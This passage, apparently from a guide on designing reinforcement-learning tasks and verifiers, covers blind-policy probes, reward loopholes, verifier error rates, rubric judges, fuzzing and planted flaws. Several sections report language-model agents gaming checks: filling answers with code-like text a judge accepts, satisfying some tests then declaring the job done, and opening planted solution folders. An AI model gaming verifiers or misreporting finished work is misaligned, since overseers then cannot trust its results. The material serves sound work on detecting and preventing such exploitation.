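Both raters were authors of the paper. They did not know which method produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On the clips that both of them rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). These limitations hardly affect the main finding, since few people would rate hopping backwards as a normal walk. They matter more for the correlations, which on HumanoidBench are based on only two tasks.

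### Hiding the observations

A policy can also genuinely succeed at a task without the ability that the task is supposed to test. To check for this, the designer trains a policy with the observations that the ability depends on blanked out. If it still does well, the task doesn't require those observations.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) searched for unintended strategies in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark for cooperation between agents. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only its own surroundings, so the team is supposed to coordinate on partial information. Ellis and colleagues trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number. These policies couldn't see friends or enemies, so they could do little more than repeat a memorised sequence of actions.

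The blind policies won surprisingly often. With the learning algorithm MAPPO, they matched normal policies on several maps, and on others they did clearly worse but still won much of the time. They failed completely on only 4 of the benchmark's 14 maps. Each map began with the same units in the same places every time, and the battles involved little chance. When the start and the dynamics are entirely deterministic, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy.

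Checking the reward would not have revealed this, because the designers did want to reward winning battles. But a researcher who used SMAC to compare how well methods react to partial information may partly have been comparing how well they memorise.

One learning algorithm isn't enough for this probe. Given only the time step on a map with 2 units against 64, MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well. A designer who had tried only MAPPO would have concluded that the map required observations.

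Ellis and colleagues also hid every feature and tried to predict the values that a trained QMIX network had assigned to situations. For most of an episode, the error was only 5 to 10 per cent of the average value.

Their replacement, SMACv2, draws the team and starting positions at random for each episode and varies sight and attack ranges by unit type. When they repeated the blind test, the blind policy learned nothing useful on any map, including those where normal policies won often. Repeating the test matters because adding randomness does not always make observations necessary.

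In the corridor, for example, a robot can reach the goal without any observations by moving right twelve times. Randomizing the start cell doesn't change this, because moving right works from every cell. Suppose instead that the robot starts in cell 6, the goal is at cell 0 or cell 12 with equal probability, and the robot can see which. A blind robot can still go right for 6 steps and, if the episode hasn't ended, left for 12. It always reaches the goal, and its average return is 8.8, compared with 9.4 for a robot that uses the observation. The designer could make the observation necessary for reliably reaching the goal by cutting the time limit below 18 steps or ending the episode when the robot reaches the wrong end of the corridor.

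### Training hard and editing what turns up

The most compute-intensive way to find unintended strategies is to train learners as hard as possible on the reward and watch what they do. The pilot runs in the previous section tested whether a learner finds the intended strategy. Here the goal is to get as much reward as possible by any means, so the designer should use several algorithms, large networks and more training than the comparison will allow. The designer should look most closely at the episodes with the highest returns and record the performance metric beside them.

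Long runs matter because a flaw can show up late. In one Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues used a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward, which weighted it properly, rose at first along with the flawed one but later fell, so a designer who stopped training while both were rising would have seen nothing wrong.

Using a model to watch the videos saves time, but the model is least reliable on high-scoring policies, which are the ones that matter here. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The model's ratings differed by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, nearly double its usual error. The model also rated some clips whose camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips.

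When odd behaviour turns up, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages it or the learner hasn't learned anything better. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the observed trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The table shows the results of this test for three versions of the corridor's reward.

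| Reward | Observed behaviour | Smallest edit | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Loops at the pad, finishes on step 60 | Remove one loop | 35 | 34 |
| Corrected | Loops at the pad, finishes on step 60 | Remove one loop | 4 | 4.2 |
| Corrected, with faulty shaping | Waits at cell 11 | Step into the goal at the end | 9.9 | 8.8 |

The robot behaves identically in the first two rows, but only the first draft of the reward function rewards looping. Under the corrected reward, looping is a failure of learning, so changing the reward to fix it would be a mistake. If an edit leaves the return unchanged, the reward does not distinguish between the original behavior and the edited one, as in Boat Race, where driving laps and stepping on and off one arrow earned the same return.

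The edited trajectory must be possible in the environment. In a simulator, the designer can reload the state just before the bad behaviour, substitute other actions and let the episode continue. This works well for a loop or a needless stop. It is much harder for a strange gait, where every step is part of the problem, so a reference solution is a better comparison in that case.

The test is particularly useful for subtle loopholes, which limit performance without ruining it. Knox and colleagues mention a racing car that never took the best line because it was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. The car looked competent, so its driving would not have alarmed a viewer.

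### Exploits that weak learners miss

A probe that relies on training can find only the strategies its learner is capable of. Pan and colleagues studied this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four environments: traffic, a simulated epidemic, insulin dosing and Riverraid. (Skalse and colleagues cite these nine settings in their work on hackability.) For each flawed reward, they trained agents on it, scored them on the true reward, and varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude.

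In five of the nine settings, optimising the flawed reward lowered the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly because the policy's behaviour changed once its network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, for example, the smaller networks let the automated cars join the motorway, so the flawed reward looked harmless. Giving the policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic, and more accurate information about infections lowered it slightly in the epidemic setting.

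Pan and colleagues built the flaws in deliberately, so the five-out-of-nine figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards go wrong. Extra capability also didn't always hurt. In the version of Riverraid that discouraged shooting, larger networks generally flew better and earned more true reward, except for the agents that found the bug. But anyone who had tested the traffic reward with a small network would have approved it.

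Checking that the flawed and true rewards were correlated would not have helped much. Measured over 30 episodes, the two were positively correlated in most settings, including some where the trained agent was exploiting the difference between them. The correlation was also higher early in training, so a designer who measures it on policies from short pilot runs will tend to overestimate how well the rewards agree later.

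When the task will be used to compare methods, the pilot learners should be at least as capable as the strongest of them, with the largest network, longest training, finest control and cleanest observations that any method will have. Extending a trend from a range of sizes is no substitute, because behaviour can change suddenly with little warning as learners get larger. Even the most capable pilot learners can't cover methods invented later. If a new method is the first to find an exploit, it will have the highest return but may score worst on the performance metric, and readers could mistake it for a poor learner.

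Designers can partly make up for weak learning algorithms by scripting shortcuts themselves. If a designer thinks of parking the car, for example, they can script it and check its score, even if no available network would discover it.

Later work on language models doesn't settle whether stronger learners exploit flaws more often:

- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size in one coding environment. Visible cheating appeared only in models that, when probed, could also reason about what the flawed evaluator would accept.
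- *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long coding tasks. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the tests they could see and on held-out tests, although even the strongest had some gap.
- *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, declines to infer any general effect of size, because models of different sizes also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

The last position seems right to me on this evidence, but a designer needs to know only that neither trend is safe to assume.

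Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 against R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* reports exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. This suggests that heavier optimisation for reward can bring out exploits without a larger model, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

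The difficulty of the pilot tasks also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that stopped cheating and solved problems properly, then later went back to cheating. When the researchers made the problems easier, one of two small models never relapsed, while the other still did. They also limited how many correct answers per step could contribute to learning, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models relapsed. A pilot that uses easy problems, or stops while the model is solving them properly, could therefore miss cheating that would appear in the real task.

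*SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict, before the full training run and with less compute, when detectable cheating will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and numbers of sampled answers. The paper presents the method as a tool for comparing the risk of different training set-ups, but it does not replace the full run.

### Environments nobody examined

The probes also don't cover situations that never came up during testing. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) base a method on this limit in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the environments the designer had in mind.

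In their example, a robot has to reach a target on a grid of dirt and grass. The designer rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them:

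P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV).

V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environments, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing the written reward. If the test environments contain no lava, V is the same whether the true reward for lava is negative, zero or positive, so the written reward gives no evidence about which of these the designer wants. The robot considers all three possibilities and plans for the worst case.

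In the experiments, lava covered about 5 per cent of the test grids, and robots that planned this way entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally. The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of known features, and it must repeatedly solve a planning problem, which limits it to small environments.

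For each term in the reward, a designer can change the weight substantially and repeat the tests. If the results stay the same, the tests provide no evidence about that term. For example, a penalty for hitting pedestrians makes no difference on empty roads, however large it is.

A frozen task fixes which situations can occur, but the designer may not have seen them all. The designer can check every start state if there are only 50, but sees only a sample if a program generates a new start for each episode, as in SMACv2. A layout that appears once in a thousand episodes has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from 500 test episodes, yet a learner that trains for a million episodes will meet it about a thousand times. Generating rare layouts on purpose is therefore worthwhile.

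### What a clean search supports

A successful exploit proves that a high-scoring unintended strategy exists, but a search that finds none can only limit how often exploitation is likely to occur. After ten independent training runs without an exploit, the true rate of exploitation could still be as high as 26 per cent. After 30 such runs, the limit falls to about 10 per cent. These figures apply only to the same learner, settings and training budget, and only if whoever watched the runs would have recognised an exploit.

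A search that finds no exploits can show that the obvious shortcuts score worse than the reference solution, that the task needs the observations it is meant to need, and that named learners with a stated budget found nothing that scores higher than the intended strategy. It cannot show that the reward never reverses the designer's preference between two policies, a standard that the hackability theorem puts out of reach for most proxies. The designer should report exactly what the search showed and publish the scripts, so that someone with a stronger learner knows what remains to be tried. When researchers compare methods on the task, they should keep recording the performance metric and watching each method's highest-scoring episodes, because those runs may find exploits that the pilot runs missed.

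## Checking rewards assigned by a program or a model

On many tasks for language-model agents, the verifier assigns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. This ranks every passing attempt above every failing one, so the ranking is wrong when bad work passes (a *false positive*) or good work fails (a *false negative*). Elegant and clumsy solutions that pass get the same reward, which is fine if the designer only cares whether the task gets done.

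### What each error does to the expected reward

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and define a rate for each kind. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong attempts that pass, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of right attempts that fail. If the errors depend on nothing else about the attempt, a wrong attempt has an expected reward of ρ⁺ and a right one has 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is

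J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

At J = 1 the verifier makes no errors, and at J = 0 right and wrong work pass equally often.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while a dishonest attempt only imitates a solution and never succeeds. The table gives the expected reward for each kind of attempt.

| Verifier | Honest attempt | Dishonest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.40 | 0 |
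| Fails 20% of right work at random | 0.32 | 0 |
| Passes 10% of wrong work at random | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Both of these errors | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Always passes the kind of wrong work that the dishonest attempt produces | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the first four rows, honesty still earns more, and the gap shrinks in proportion to J. In the last row, honesty earns less.

The error rates are almost no help in predicting that reversal. If one attempt in 1,000 is dishonest before training and the rest are honest, fewer than 0.2 per cent of wrong attempts pass, and J is above 0.998. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its expected reward and rescales the total to 100 per cent. The ratio of dishonest to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 2.5 per round, so dishonest attempts make up about 60 per cent of the total after eight rounds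 and 90 per cent after ten. In a real run, honest attempts would also improve, which would slow this growth, but the dishonest share would keep rising unless honest attempts succeeded every time.

A random false positive can't spread in this way, because nothing the model does makes it happen again. Gupta and Joshi therefore separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the model produces the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. Models can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English and the model began to answer in Chinese.

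Random errors still matter when a task is hard. If a model solves a task 1 per cent of the time and the verifier passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, about five wrong answers earn a reward for every right one. A designer who estimated discoverability from repeated samples would put it at nearly six times its true value.

### Four checks that start from a reference solution

The designer can find many of these errors with the reference solution and a few altered copies of it. Suppose an agent has to write a program that drives the corridor robot from cell 0 to cell 12 within 60 steps. One lenient candidate verifier accepts the program's own report that the robot has arrived. A stricter one requires exactly the reference solution's twelve moves.

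| Submission | Should it pass? | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, twelve moves right | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing, with the environment left untouched | No | Fail | Fail |
| Eleven moves right and a report of arrival | No | Pass | Fail |
| Twelve moves right with a pause halfway | Yes | Pass | Fail |

Both verifiers get the first two submissions right. Among the altered solutions, the lenient verifier accepts an incorrect one (a false positive), and the strict verifier rejects a correct one (a false negative). A better verifier would read the robot's position from the simulator.

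**The reference solution must pass the verifier.** It should run under the same restrictions as the agent. Running it catches a verifier that crashes or looks for a file that nobody created. It can miss a misunderstanding that the author built into both the solution and the verifier, so it helps if a second person writes a solution from the instruction alone. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of automatically generated tasks. The instruction was to make a web server listen on a particular address and port. The verifier searched the configuration for the port number in a form that did not allow for the address, so a configuration that followed the instruction failed.

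**The verifier must reject an untouched environment.** If it doesn't, it is checking something that was already true before the model acted. For written answers, the equivalent test is to submit a blank answer before training, which takes seconds. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed because the model had found answers that its judge wrongly accepted, and 88 per cent of the false positives were empty.

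**A verifier must pass or fail an altered solution according to whether it is still correct.** A solution should still pass after a change that leaves it correct, such as a different file layout where the instruction allows it, and fail after a change that makes it incorrect, even if everything else looks right. The designer needs to test both kinds of change, since a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on incorrect solutions alone.

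**Comparing verifiers of different strictness on the same outputs helps find errors.** Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so a person can review those cases first. The stricter verifier is not always right. Agreement is limited evidence of correctness, because two verifiers can make the same mistake.

### Altered actions and real trajectories in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of testing to a large benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. For most of them, human annotators wrote down the shortest sequence of actions that completes the task. The verifier ignores actions that only read information, because there are many reasonable ways to look something up. It compares every action that changes something with the annotators' sequence. It also checks the order of actions when one depends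 on another, and their timing when the scenario specifies it. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text means the same as the reference.

Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways known to keep the solution valid or make it invalid, then checked that the verifier accepted or rejected each version correctly. For instance, swapping two independent actions should still pass, while replying to the wrong email should fail. These tests run quickly enough to repeat after every change to the verifier. But they cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and Froger and colleagues point out that an altered reference solution may look nothing like what a real agent does.

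They therefore also hand-labelled 450 trajectories from real agents. For comparison, they gave a language model all the actions and criteria at once and asked for a verdict.

| Verifier | Agreement with the labels | Share of passes that were right (precision) | Share of good work that passed (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

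Together these figures imply that the language model alone passed about a third of the failed trajectories, while Gaia2's verifier passed fewer than 1 per cent.

Gaia2's verifier still relies on a language model to check free text. Replacing that model with either of two others lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.89, so the verifier rejected roughly twice the share of good work. The drop may have occurred because Froger and colleagues had adjusted the prompts for the original model. A designer who freezes such a task also has to freeze the judging model's version and prompts, and should prefer a model that its provider cannot withdraw or silently update.

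Training exposed a flaw in the first version of the verifier. In scenarios where the agent has to find something out, its final message to the user is the only action that counts, so the verdict depends heavily on the language model. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex text that resembled code and contained no answer, and the language model accepted it. A general check on the text's style stopped the problem in later runs. Testing the verifier on altered correct answers would not have produced such a message, which is a good reason to include a pilot training run among the checks on any verifier that contains a language model.

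### Fuzzing a verifier before training

*Fuzzing* is a software-testing technique that feeds a program many odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for answers to arithmetic problems, structured requests to other programs (*tool calls*), and short Python functions. For each kind of output, Ray wrote a faulty verifier and a stricter one, generated outputs whose correctness was known in advance, and ran both on the same outputs. The outputs that only the faulty verifier accepted were the candidates for exploitation.

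A programmer in a hurry might introduce faults like these. A mathematics verifier takes the first number in the text as the answer or ignores a contradiction between two final answers. A verifier for tool calls checks that the required fields exist but not what they contain. A code verifier runs only the tests the agent can see or treats printed text as proof that the function works. Over ten repetitions, the faulty verifiers accepted an average of 83 per cent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none.

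Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time, which shows a designer where the effort pays off.

| Output | Wrong cases | Accepted before the fixes | Check that removed the most | Accepted after all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | Require a marked final answer (72 fewer) | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | Check the values as well as the fields (187 fewer) | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 55 | Ignore printed text (29 fewer) | 0 |

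The rates of zero are weaker evidence for the fixes than they seem. Ray planted the faults, wrote the fixes and generated the test cases, so the fixes were bound to do well. The test sets for tool calls and code also contained no correct work, so a verifier that rejected every submission would have scored just as well on them. Ray notes that a rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

For a more realistic test, Ray ran some of the same cases through existing software. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematics, accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right value appeared in the prose, but without the clearly marked final answer that Ray's rules require. Another designer might reasonably count some of these as correct, so the disagreement is partly about the rules. A second checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted the same 40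 correct answers and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. An open-source validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but it couldn't parse any of them. A useful report therefore gives the share of outputs that the verifier could parse alongside its error rates.

Fixing a task also requires recording the configuration of the library that checks answers, as well as its name. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of answers that were all equivalent to the reference answer. Two configurations of the same mathematics library disagreed on 49.9 per cent of them.

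Ray then had two simple learning procedures choose among ready-made outputs to earn reward. With the faulty mathematics verifier, one of them reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15 per cent of its outputs were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and correctness were both 0.76. Random querying found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, but this reflects the pool more than verifiers in general, since about three-quarters of the pool's outputs must have been exploits if the draws were independent. Ray trained no language model, so the study shows how a learner can concentrate on a verifier's faults, but not how quickly a language model would do so.

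### Screening thousands of environments

TMax, a collection of 14,000 generated command-line tasks, is too large for anyone to write altered solutions by hand. Yao and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each task's instruction, verifier and set-up files without running anything. The model judged whether a competent agent that followed the instruction could understand the task and pass, and whether passing would require doing the work. It then labelled each environment as clean or as having one of seven kinds of defect.

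- The verifier is too weak, for example because it checks the format of a result but not its content.
- The verifier demands something the instruction does not ask for, or contradicts it.
- The environment lacks a file, program or service that the task needs.
- A file or the instruction itself reveals the answer.
- The instruction has two reasonable readings and the verifier accepts only one.
- The task requires no meaningful work.
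- Something else is wrong, such as a verifier that crashes.

The screening classed 35.8 per cent of TMax environments as clean and 40.4 per cent as having too weak a verifier. In two other collections, 10.1 and 3.3 per cent were classed as clean. In a second stage, an agent running GPT-5.4 attempted each clean TMax environment twice, and Yao and colleagues removed those it failed both times. About 3,500 environments remained, roughly a quarter of the original collection.

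A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged 120 of the TMax environments without seeing the first verdicts. It confirmed a defect in 94 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had marked defective, but agreed with only 6 of the 15 clean verdicts. With so few clean verdicts, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 68 per cent. Even so, Yao and colleagues conclude that the clean rates may be too high, and a designer should treat a "clean" verdict from a model as a reason to start testing an environment. The second stage does not help much with weak verifiers, because they make it easier for the agent to pass.

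Screening seemed to improve training. Yao and colleagues trained four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the screened set and compared them with the results TMax's developers had reported for the same base models trained on all of TMax. With the screened set, the improvement over the base model was on average 106 per cent larger on one benchmark of terminal work and 30 per cent larger on another. Part of the difference may come from changes that Yao and colleagues made to the infrastructure for their own runs.

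Yao and colleagues also trained a model on 3,500 environments drawn at random from the unscreened collection. This comparison is fairer because the two sets are the same size, and they present it as evidence that unscreened environments encourage shortcuts. But it can't isolate the effect of better verifiers, because the screened set also excluded tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve. A small model would probably have learned nothing from those tasks, however well their verifiers worked.

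An earlier experiment in the same study used TermiGen, one of the two less clean collections, and gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. One model's reward and its score on held-out TermiGen tasks both rose during training, but its results on outside benchmarks got worse. Yao and colleagues found that it had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the job finished. The held-out tasks couldn't reveal this because their verifiers had the same weaknesses. A designer needs at least some held-out tasks marked by a different verifier or a person.

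### When a language model is the judge

Questions in medicine or science often have no single correct answer that a program can check against. A common solution is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. A language model, the *judge*, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the judge is unreliable.

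They first compared candidate judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models on answers to 2,000 training questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 76 to 82 per cent of criteria, depending on the subject, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each judge in each subject.

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly rejected before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected during training |
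|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two middle columns give shares of all judgements, so they understate the false-positive and false-negative rates defined earlier. The last column takes the criteria that the judge credited at one check but not at the previous one, and gives the share that all three panel members rejected. It therefore measures how much of the apparent progress was false. With the weak judge in medicine, this share reached nearly two-thirds, although the judge had wrongly credited only about one criterion in ten before training.

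The medical runs differed similarly on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.316 and was still rising at the end.

The judges' mistakes suggest which altered answers a designer should try. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three groups. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the other 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic. A designer can take a good answer, delete one of two required facts, remove a stated reason or replace a drug with a related one, and check whether the judge still gives credit. These tests are worth running on a strong judge too, because the proportions were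 almost the same for the weak and strong judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

A reliable judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the original model's answers with those of a model trained using the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science after training with the strong judge, and by 2.3 and 1.7 points after training with the weak one.

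The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's criteria also tend to reward presence, so its rising score under the strong judge is weaker evidence of better answers than it appears. Checking the judge's verdict on each criterion would not have exposed this problem, but ranking whole answers and comparing the order with the rubric's scores, as with any other reward, might have.

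Each set-up had only one training run, and the language models on the panel may share the judges' mistakes. But the medical result with the weak judge recurred with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which makes it less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

### How much error training tolerates

Some studies conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others conclude that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi use results from their review to show that most of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error.

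| Error during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Rewards reversed on 10% of individual answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
| 10% of reference answers replaced with the model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lost |
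| All reference answers replaced in this way | 9.8 points lost |
| Any answer containing a certain word passes | Success fell from 85.6% to 0.6% |

These experiments used different tasks and models, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but in the second row a different model failed even though J was still 0.4. The result in the last row is far worse than the rest because the model could learn to produce the trigger word. In the same set of experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because using it added too little reward.

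One group advises designers to avoid false positives above all, while another advises them to maximise J, which weighs false positives and false negatives equally. Results on code generation somewhat favour avoiding false positives. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Avoiding false positives also looks safer because J does not distinguish random false positives from exploitable ones. But false negatives also do harm, and rule-based checkers can make many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which such checkers passed 86 to 93 per cent of correct mathematics answers, but only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers to general science questions.

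Better results after training do not prove that the verifier works. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards were small or absent in two other model families, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Useful controls include a pilot run with random rewards and a test on a second model family. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

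The error rate also depends on which model produces the answers. In a study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. A designer can do this before freezing the task by using outputs from a pilot run.

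### Planting flaws to test the checks

Even after all these procedures, the designer doesn't know what they missed. Planting a flaw in an environment on purpose can help them find out, because they know where the flaw is and can record every time the agent uses it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) present a general method for wrapping an existing environment in a layer that adds a flaw and a detector for it, so no person or model has to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards. They tried it on text-based games with four classes of flaw: an exposed solution, a bug in the game's code, access to an opponent's instructions, and the ability to change what the opponent sees. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did the same for 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder with each task's solution and tests, and logged any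 access to it.

Both papers measure how often models exploit flaws, but a designer can also plant flaws to measure how well a checking procedure works. Suppose the designer plants 20 flaws in copies of the environments, and a colleague who does not know about them runs the usual checks. If the checks find 15, they catch about 75 per cent. If they also find 6 genuine flaws, there are probably about 8 in total, so about 2 remain. This estimate assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful, since people tend to plant flaws they have already thought of. The catch rate is more useful as a minimum standard. A procedure that misses half of the planted flaws is not reliable enough for approving a task.

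The designer can test a monitor, whether a person or a language model, in the same way. The detector marks the recorded runs that used the planted flaw, and the designer counts how many of those the monitor also flags. In an unmarked run, the agent may still have exploited a flaw that nobody planted, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* presents its rates as lower bounds. Marked runs also need some interpretation, because the notice in the planted folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them, and one model that read them disclosed this in its final report.

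How often a model exploits one class of flaw does not reliably predict how often it will exploit another. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened the exposed solution but used the planted bug in 28 per cent of its runs. Grok-4.1-fast opened the solution in 56 per cent and used the bug in 32 per cent. Designers should therefore plant several classes of flaw and test more than one model. They should also include hard tasks, because models exploited flaws more often at higher difficulty in most of the games, and long runs, because models often found the exposed solution only after several games.

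The wording of the task also affects how often models exploit flaws. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 per cent of runs with no warning and 15.9 per cent after a general warning against unintended solutions. It opened none when told not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7 per cent of runs with no warning, 59.8 per cent after the general warning, and 16.3 per cent when the instruction named the forbidden folder. An instruction can reduce exploitation, but the designer should still close any flaw the checks find. The designer must also remove the planted flaws before freezing the task, then rerun the reference solution in case removing them broke something.

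## Keeping the task independent of the methods it will compare

Designers need pilot runs to test whether the intended strategy is discoverable, and when a run fails, they usually change the task and try again. If every pilot run uses the same algorithm, each change makes the task suit that algorithm a little better. This biases the later comparison towards that algorithm, even if nobody intended it.

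Knox and colleagues call this way of working *trial-and-error reward design*. They object that a problem should not change to suit one candidate solution, and that a reward tuned this way may work well only under the conditions in which the designer tested it, including the algorithm and the length of training. They suspect that designers usually train for longer once the reward is final, so even the favoured algorithm then runs under untested conditions. Muslimani and colleagues share the concern, which is one reason they recommend comparing rankings of trajectories, a check that can't favour a learning algorithm because it doesn't involve one.

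### What it means to overfit a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, borrow the term *overfitting* from supervised learning, where it describes a model that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. They apply it to a reward function that does well in the *learning contexts* used to design it but badly in others. A learning context is everything needed to train a policy except the reward: the algorithm, its settings and the rest of the environment.

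Let M(r, D) be the average score, on the performance metric, of policies trained with reward r in a set of contexts D. Let D₁ be the contexts the designer tried, and D the wider range in which people will use the reward. Then r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

r₁ gives better results than r₂ with the learners the designer tried, but r₂ does better across all learners. Which one is judged better depends on what D contains, which someone has to choose.

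A reward function can rank every trajectory as the designer does and still be overfitted to one algorithm, so that algorithm learns from it much faster than another does.

The definition also misses a case that matters for comparisons. Suppose the corridor's designer freezes a reward that includes potential-based shaping, and the shaping helps some algorithms much more than others. If it harms none of them, the average result improves and the formula does not count the reward as overfitted, even though the shaping would widen the gap between the algorithms it helps most and the rest.

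### 5,196 rewards for one small grid

Booth and colleagues measured overfitting in Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The performance metric is the number of steps without hunger. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers chose these numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, dropped functions that obviously made it best to stay at the water, and kept 5,196.

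For each reward function in each setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They summed the performance metric over all of training, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour. They then ranked the reward functions in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the measure that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based on.

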